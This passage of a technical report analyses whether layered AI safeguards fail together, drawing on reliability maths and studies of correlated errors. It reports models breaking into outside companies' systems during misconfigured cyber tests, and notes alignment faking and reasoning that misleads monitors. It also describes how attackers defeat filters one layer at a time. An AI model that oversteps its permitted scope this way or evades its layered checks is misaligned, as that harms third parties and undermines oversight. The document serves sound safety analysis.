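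| 2r²t per flight hour | 2r²t per hour of service | m₁ × m₂ per harmful request |

A miss rate of 1% therefore cannot go into 2r²t, which needs a number of failures per hour.

### When a layer stops working

Suppose each of two layers fails once per 1,000 hours, and staff take ten hours to notice and restore it.

- Independent outages: 2 × 0.001² × 10 = 0.00002, or 2 in 100,000 per hour
- Shared outages, if one in 20 disables both layers: 2 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.0001, or 10 in 100,000 per hour

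With independent outages alone, both layers would be down together about once in six years. The shared outages, perhaps caused by a bad software update, raise that to about once a year.

These frequencies understate the difference. On an aircraft the harm comes when the second engine stops, but a service with no working safeguards keeps answering requests, so the length of the outage matters too. When two independent outages overlap, they do so for five hours on average, because the second can begin at any point during the first. A shared outage leaves both layers off for the full ten hours. Shared outages therefore leave the service unprotected for 0.1% of all hours, ten times the 0.01% from independent outages.

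Shortening t also helps more than it does on an aircraft. If staff restored layers in one hour instead of ten, the service would be unprotected for about 0.01% of the time instead of 0.11%, even though shared outages would be just as frequent. Unlike a flight crew over the ocean, an operator can also stop the service. Software that did this whenever a layer failed to respond could cut t to seconds, but every false alarm would interrupt users.

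### When a layer misses a request

If two layers each miss 1% of harmful requests and their errors are independent, one request in 10,000 gets past both. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, warn that such claims of independence are "rarely (if ever) correct". One reason is that some requests are harder to judge than others.

Suppose 1% of harmful requests are hard to detect. Each layer misses 60% of those and 0.4% of the rest, and within each group the layers' errors are independent.

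- One layer misses: 0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.004 = 0.00996, or about 1%
- Both layers miss: 0.01 × 0.6² + 0.99 × 0.004² = 0.0036, or 0.36%
- Product of the two average miss rates: 0.00996² = 0.0001, or 0.01%

About 36 times as many requests get through as multiplying the layers' miss rates would give, and nearly all of them are hard ones. A third layer of the same kind would lower the share of requests that get through from 0.36% to 0.22%, whereas the simple product would fall by 99%.

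Littlewood and Strigini use the same calculation to choose between intrusion detectors, programs that look for attacks on a computer network. They recommend pairing detectors with different weaknesses. If each layer in the example found a different 1% of requests hard, with no overlap, only 0.006% of requests would get past both. That is lower than the rate if the layers failed independently, although neither layer has become more accurate.

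Some layers cannot detect certain attacks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) gives an illustrative example in which the model refuses 60% of one kind of attack, an input filter stops 70% and an output filter stops 50%, so only 6% get through (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5). But if a user asks for a document they have no right to see, all three layers let the request through because nothing in its wording is harmful, and only an access check on the document itself helps.

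The combined miss rate also depends on how developers connect the layers. Anthropic describes a system in which a first classifier that uses little compute screens every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to a stronger second classifier. A harmful conversation that the first classifier misses never reaches the second, so the miss rates roughly add instead of multiplying. If each classifier missed 1% of the harmful conversations it saw, the pair would miss about 2%, roughly 200 times the 0.01% that multiplying the rates would give. The arrangement saves compute and avoids needless refusals, and Anthropic can reduce the first classifier's misses by setting it to flag more conversations.

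### Alignment techniques with shared weaknesses

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies the multiplication to alignment techniques, which are methods of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Suppose ten techniques each have a one in ten chance of failing, and any one of them is enough for safety. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, it is still one in ten, and a single technique with a one in 100 chance of failing would be safer than all ten.

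To see which case is closer to the truth, Dung and Mai check seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. The three that are easiest to adopt have five of these weaknesses in common:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the better ones
- the same method with an AI system doing the rating
- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model

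All three could fail if, for example, a model only pretended to be aligned during training, or if good behaviour in training did not carry over to new situations. By contrast, AI debate (in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge) and representation engineering (which changes a model's internal activity directly) share only the second of those weaknesses.

Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique with different weaknesses to a more reliable one that shares the weaknesses of existing techniques. For example, suppose an existing layer misses 1% of harmful requests. If a second layer also misses 1%, and the first layer misses half of those too, 0.5% get past both. If the second layer instead misses 10%, but independently of the first, only 0.1% get past both.

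They call their analysis exploratory. It cannot supply a shared fraction, because two techniques may be weak under the same condition without both failing when it arises, and because the analysis does not estimate how often any condition arises. The one in ten in their example is the chance that a technique fails at all, not a rate per hour or a share of requests, so multiplying it by a filter's miss rate would not give a meaningful result.

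### The shared-cause floor

Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a proposed design for layered protections, proves a limit on what extra layers can guarantee. Let γ (gamma) be the highest probability of a condition that could defeat every layer at once, and suppose the layers fail independently the rest of the time. Then

chance that all layers miss ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × product of their miss rates

The table uses a γ of one in 1,000 and layers that each miss 1% when the shared condition is absent.

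| Layers | Misses per million harmful requests, if independent | Upper limit with the shared condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,990 |
| 2 | 100 | 1,100 |
| 3 | 1 | 1,001 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1,000 |

The second layer helps a great deal, but the third and fourth barely help. A developer could not guarantee at most 100 misses per million with any number of such layers unless it first brought γ below one in 10,000. Jones's finding about redundant hardware at NASA has the same basis.

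Eslamimehr's result limits how low a risk a developer can prove, but the real risk may be lower. The limit assumes the worst case, in which every layer misses whenever the shared condition occurs. If one layer still catches half the requests under that condition, the real risk is about half the limit. A new layer can therefore lower the limit if the shared condition does not affect it. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on protection systems at the Large Hadron Collider, suggests looking for such layers among those that measure different things or use different technology, signal paths or power sources. For an AI system, an access check on a document might be such a layer, but a second language model would not.

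The mechanism that combines the layers' outputs can also set a minimum failure rate. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) analyses a system in which three language models read hazard warnings from a chemicals regulator's web pages and a program takes the majority answer. If that program fails on 5% of requests, the system fails on at least 5%, however good the models are. Layered safeguards seldom use majority voting, since any one layer can usually block a request, but they still need software to carry out the block.

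### What counts as exposure

Engine hours are a fair measure of exposure because an engine can fail in any of them. The equivalent for safeguards is the number of harmful requests rather than all requests, because a million requests for recipes don't test whether a filter would stop a request for help with a weapon. An operator cannot count harmful requests exactly, since the ones its layers miss look like ordinary traffic.

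AI developers count test attacks instead. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports how often testers broke through successive versions of Anthropic's classifiers. An attack method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Anthropic gives the figure for the final version.

| Version | Vulnerabilities found | Test queries | Per 1,000 queries |
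|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 |

These figures are not equivalent to shutdown rates because they measure how often testers discover a method of attack, not the share of harmful requests that succeed. One discovered method might work thousands of times. The counts are also small. If the first and last versions were equally easy to break, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in seven.

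Repeating a request also adds little exposure. Tunctürk and colleagues tested each model on the same nine substances, ten times each. The weakest model failed all ten times on three of them, so its 30 failures are closer to three independent pieces of evidence.

Analysts also have to decide what counts as a failure, just as regulators have to decide whether to count an engine that the crew throttled back but did not shut down. One AI judge in Yang's study referred 47 of 560 dangerous actions to a human instead of blocking them. Five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether Yang counted such referrals as catches or misses.

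### When developers replace a model

The FAA has usually wanted 250,000 hours of experience with one combination of airframe and engine before judging it. AI developers may replace a model and its safeguards within months. Between the first two versions in the table, Anthropic changed both the classifiers and the model they protected. Cunningham and colleagues think the change of model mattered little, but the old rate clearly did not apply to the new classifiers.

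An AI model can also be changed without the operator's knowledge, whereas an airline would know if a different engine had been fitted. Yang requested one version of an AI judge and received another in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the substitution was the field that records which model answered each call.

New models can also fail in new ways. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that the company had released to some of its own staff. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not covered, and the company paused access while it built new tests and monitoring. Miss rates measured on the old tests would not have reflected those failures.

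The shared fraction may also change. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that different models' errors grow more alike as the models become more capable. If so, better models would miss fewer requests, but a larger fraction of those misses would be shared, much as β rises when engineers remove only the independent causes of engine failure.

### People who search for weak points

Attackers look for weaknesses in safeguards, unlike the weather and worn bearings that cause engine failures. In the earlier example, 1% of harmful requests were hard, and 0.36% of all harmful requests got past both layers. An attacker who learns to write hard requests can send only those, and 36% of them will get past both layers, a hundredfold increase in risk with no change to either layer.

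Attackers who find a hole in a system may also exploit it intensively until somebody fixes it, as Littlewood and Strigini point out. They suggest measuring the time to the first successful intrusion separately from what follows. The per-request calculation treats each request as an independent draw from the same mix, so it neither accounts for this reuse nor separates the first success from later ones.

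The miss rate therefore depends on the attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards on small open models. With the best safeguard in place, one automated attack succeeded 3% of the time. Another, in which an AI model rewrote its own prompts, succeeded 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the effort. Where the data were good enough to tell, they also found that miss rates measured one layer at a time understated how often attacks got through all the layers.

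Multiplying the layers' miss rates can badly overstate how many attempts an attacker needs. Getting past two independent layers that each miss 1% of attacks should take about 10,000 random attempts. But if the attacker can tell which layer blocked a request, and can vary the part that fools one layer without changing the part that fools the other, about 100 attempts on each may be enough. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite earlier work in which researchers defeated a set of safeguards this way, one stage at a time.

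### Whether anyone notices a failure

A crew knows within moments that an engine has stopped, and it diverts. But when a safeguard misses a request, the user gets an answer and the service keeps running, so the operator may learn of the miss only if a later review finds it.

Outages can also last a long time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months, or about 8,000 hours. In the outage example, the exact form, 1 − e^(−rt), gives a 99.97% chance that the other layer would also fail in that time. Even a layer that failed once in 100,000 hours would have about an 8% chance of failing in that time.

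Operators can shorten t by regularly sending each layer test requests it should block. An hourly test would reveal a filter that someone had switched off, but not a new kind of attack that the filter was never able to recognise.

### Why the calculation is still useful

Darapaneni and colleagues list several ways layers can fail together, but still call the product of miss rates "the right starting point". To calculate it, a developer has to set out which layers can stop which attacks. In their example, the calculation showed that none of the three layers could stop a user from retrieving a forbidden document, although three had seemed like plenty.

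Littlewood and Strigini defend rough probabilities on similar grounds. Someone who calls a system "sufficiently secure" is already making a judgement about probability, and writing it down lets others question the assumptions. A model can also show which of two designs is better, or which input matters most, over a wide range of values. In the outage example, halving the shared fraction would cut the frequency of double outages from 12 to 7 in 100,000 hours, while halving the repair time would cut it only to 11.

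The calculation also gives a range for the share of requests that both layers miss. This share can't exceed the better layer's miss rate, and if the layers' errors tend to coincide, it is higher than the product of their miss rates. For two such layers that each miss 1% of requests, the share is between 0.01% and 1%. A developer that needs it to be at most 0.5% might accept that range after a little testing, but one that needs at most 0.02% would have to show that the layers are almost independent.

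Unlike an aviation regulator, the developer can test this directly by sending the same harmful requests to both layers and counting how many get past each one and how many get past both. With 3,000 requests in the earlier proportions, probably none would get past both layers if they failed independently, but about 11 would if both were weak against the same hard requests. The result would apply only to attacks like those tested.

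## Evidence on whether AI safeguards fail together

Only a few studies have measured whether two safeguards miss the same harmful requests. Most of the evidence concerns AI models that write the same program, answer the same questions or judge the same answers. Almost all of it shows more joint failures than there would be if the failures were independent, sometimes a few times and sometimes hundreds of times as many.

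### Separately written programs

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports the best-known experiment. It tested the method that Eckhardt and Lee had modelled, in which a computer takes the majority answer of separately written programs. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. After each program had passed 200 test cases, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

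The programs were reliable, but they tended to fail on the same inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if their failures were independent. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, compared with an expected count of less than one.

The students made similar mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not once a computer rounds the numbers. Others checked for only one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. About half the faults occurred in more than one program, and students at both universities made them.

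Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to invent the method, and former students of his argued that writing the programs in a more disciplined way would have removed most of these faults. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their critics had published no test of independence. They added that a NASA-led study of 20 programs, written by a method close to the one the critics recommended, had also found dependent failures. But these were small programs, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they had used.

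Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. Combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 test cases. The table compares the two experiments. Its independent predictions for votes assume that the programs fail independently, and come from multiplying their separate failure rates.

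| In a million inputs | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 126 | 115 |
| Average failures of a majority vote of three | about 40 | 131 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 1 | 0.3 |

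Voting helped in both experiments. It made the students' programs about 18 times more reliable on average, but it would have made them over 600 times more reliable if they had failed independently.

The agents' programs look closer to independent if we count the inputs on which at least two failed, which were 3.7 times the prediction. But failed votes were over 400 times the prediction, compared with nearly 40 times for the students, which makes the agents' programs look much less independent. The first count treats an input as one joint failure whether two programs fail on it or twenty. Many of the agents' programs failed on exactly the same inputs, often because they drew the wrong circle around three points, and a vote fails whenever two of its three programs share such a mistake. Using different programming languages did not prevent this, as 81 of 146 pairs of faulty programs in different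 languages failed on identical inputs.

The fall from 387 failures to 131 also overstates the benefit of voting. One program failed 10,469 times, more than all the others combined, and two better programs could usually outvote it. The other 47 failed 173 times on average, not much more than the 131 failures for a vote of three.

### Programs by different AI models

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for a larger set of 224 programming-contest problems, in five languages and with three styles of instruction. They discarded programs that failed basic tests and ran the rest on about 30 further tests per problem. They then simulated majority votes and compared the improvement with what they would expect if the programs failed independently.

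Average reliability rose from 88% for a single program to 90% for a vote of three and 91% for a vote of five. If the programs had failed independently, a vote of five would have reached about 95%, so the actual gain was only 44% of what independence would have given. For a vote of three, it was 43%.

Using different models helped most. Five programs from one model captured 24% of the possible gain, while five from at least two models captured 44%. Mixing programming languages raised the share from 37% to 44%, and varying the instructions raised it only from 42% to 44%. The best pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, captured 69%.

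Even so, no mixture beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone was 98% reliable, and the most reliable pair, which included it, reached 97%. This result is less worrying for safeguards, which seldom use majority voting. Adding a weak layer can cause more false alarms, but it cannot let more harmful requests through.

The failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest number a problem allowed. On ordinary tests, 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain, and on unusual inputs 72% did. That is a bad sign for safeguards, which have to handle unusual requests.

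Different failures can also come from the same mistake. Nogueira and colleagues examined 34 partly correct programs for one problem and found 16 patterns of failed tests, most of which came from the same faulty reasoning. Two safeguards could likewise miss different requests in one test for the same reason, then miss the same requests in another.

### Models that give the same wrong answer

If two models give different wrong answers, their disagreement shows that something needs checking. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer instead. The study compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions,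 most with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Two models can easily agree more often than random picking would predict, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not a shared fraction like β and does not give the chance that the second model is wrong when the first one is.

More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when the models came from different companies. Agreement was about two percentage points higher in the first set, and seven in the second, when the models came from the same company.

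A model that checks another can miss mistakes they both make. Kim and colleagues graded models using other models' answers as the answer key. They found that each model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tried to separate this effect from accuracy. Two good models often agree because both are usually right, so the researchers measured how much more models agreed than independent models of the same accuracy would. They then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models. The judges favoured models similar to themselves, and after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations between similarity and the judges' scores still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. One Qwen judge marked a smaller Qwen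 model right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%.

Goel and colleagues found the trend mentioned earlier, that more capable models make more similar mistakes, across more than 100 models whose weights anyone can download. In the code experiment, however, the stronger models had more distinctive failures. Goel and colleagues measured matching answers, while the code experiment measured failures on the same tests. Several of the twelve coding models were also small, and the weaker ones shared simple mistakes that the stronger ones avoided. A developer that upgrades both of its safeguards therefore cannot assume that their misses will overlap more or less than before, and has to measure the overlap again.

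### Panels of AI judges

Developers often ask several models to judge the same output, in the hope that their errors will cancel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on three datasets. In two of them, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In the third, they chose the more likely of two explanations. Each dataset supplied 1,000 items that 100 people had labelled, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct.

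In the first dataset, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 means that they always err together. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6.

| Dataset | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge | Majority, if errors were independent |
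|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 92% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96% |

In the first dataset, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item on average. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, but nine equally accurate judges with independent errors would have been right 99.99% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap.

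Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Kohli allowed for this by grouping items by how much people had disagreed about them, but this explained only 7% of the gap in the first dataset, or 14% with finer groups. These figures may understate the effect of ambiguity, because the items that are hard for models aren't necessarily the ones people disagree about. However, the nine judges were also equivalent to only two independent ones on a different task, choosing the better of two AI answers.

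Using a second judge from another company may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.42 between the errors of leading models from different companies, slightly higher than the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. If two safeguards each missed 1% of harmful requests and their errors had a correlation of 0.42, both would miss the same 0.43% of harmful requests, about 43 times the 0.01% expected if their errors were independent.

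Pairing a leading model with a smaller open-weight one made their errors more independent than pairing two models of the same kind. But the panel with the most independent errors was not always the most accurate, because the smaller models made more mistakes.

Adding a safeguard that uses a different method can reduce joint failures more than adding one that uses a different model. Yang found that fixed rules and an AI judge failed almost independently, whereas two AI judges failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

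### One misconfiguration in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

A 2026 case shows how, outside a benchmark, one mistake can affect several protections. Anthropic regularly tests whether its Claude models can break into simulated computer systems. In some of these tests, a misconfiguration left the model connected to the real internet, and the model broke into the systems of outside organisations. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four such incidents, involving four models and seven test runs. The same outside company had built all the tests.

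The misconfiguration removed the first protection, the isolated network. It also weakened the second, the model's training to avoid harm. The model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open, so a model that relied on those instructions could mistake a real company for part of the exercise.

Anthropic had turned off a third protection, the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, to measure what the models could do without them. The misconfiguration did not cause this decision, but the decision relied on the network being isolated. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that testing without these safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". Multiplying the network's failure rate by the filters' failure rate would have made no sense here,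 because the filters were certain to be off.

Monitoring failed separately. Neither company knew about the open connection until Anthropic reviewed its records in July, although the earliest incident was in January. Anthropic says it would have helped to check every route to the internet beforehand and to watch the tests as they ran.

One misconfiguration removed one protection and weakened another when nothing else was in place to stop the model, but it does not explain everything the models did. In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had discounted evidence that the systems were real. When Anthropic reran parts of one incident with stronger evidence that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 behaved much the same until the evidence was unmistakable, so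 correct instructions alone might not have stopped it. Claude Opus 4.7, however, attacked much less often when Anthropic added signs that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic also built a simulated test with a similar misconfiguration. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. These figures are more useful for the calculation than an average failure rate, because they estimate how often the model's training fails once the isolation has already failed. They are still uncertain because the newer models acted only after saying, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic found that most of its current filters and monitors would have caught the incidents it studied closely, but that a model's mistaken reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it.

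These incidents cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. Anthropic's first review covered about 141,000 test runs, but the models faced this hazard only in runs where the connection was open. Four of the seven harmful runs were attempts at the same test against the same company, so they are not seven separate pieces of evidence. Anthropic investigated its own models and has given METR, an independent evaluator, access to the records for a separate investigation.

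### From test results to rates in service

The correlations in these studies depend on the questions the researchers asked, so none of them is a fixed property of a pair of models. In the earlier example, the requests that were hard for both layers made up 1% of the total. Suppose they made up 10% instead and the layers did not change.

| Share of harmful requests that are hard | Both layers miss | If independent | Ratio | Correlation of errors |
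|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.36% | 0.01% | 36 | 0.36 |
| 10% | 3.6% | 0.40% | 9 | 0.54 |

The ratio falls while the correlation rises, so the layers look more independent by the first measure and less independent by the second. A developer who applied either number from a published study to its own traffic could be wrong by a large factor.

The published figures also depend on which questions the researchers chose. Nogueira and colleagues left out 824 problems as too hard and 342 as too easy, so their 44% describes problems of medium difficulty. The language and multiple-choice tests did not include attackers searching for weak points. Developers have since replaced many of the models in these studies with more capable ones.

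*Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that nobody has directly tested whether models that write, defend and attack the same software all fail together. It suggests comparing how often a checking model misses the writing model's flaws with how often it misses flaws from an unrelated source. If the checking model missed 20% of the writing model's flaws and 10% of the unrelated ones, joint failures would be twice as common as independence predicts.

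Very reliable safeguards would be even harder to test. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required failure rates are extremely low. If two layers each missed one harmful request in 10,000 and failed independently, one in 100 million would get past both. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate was no higher would take about 300 million harmful test requests, with none getting past both layers.

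Strong dependence is much easier to detect. If the second layer missed half of the requests that got past the first, about 60,000 test requests would give a 95% chance that at least one gets past both.
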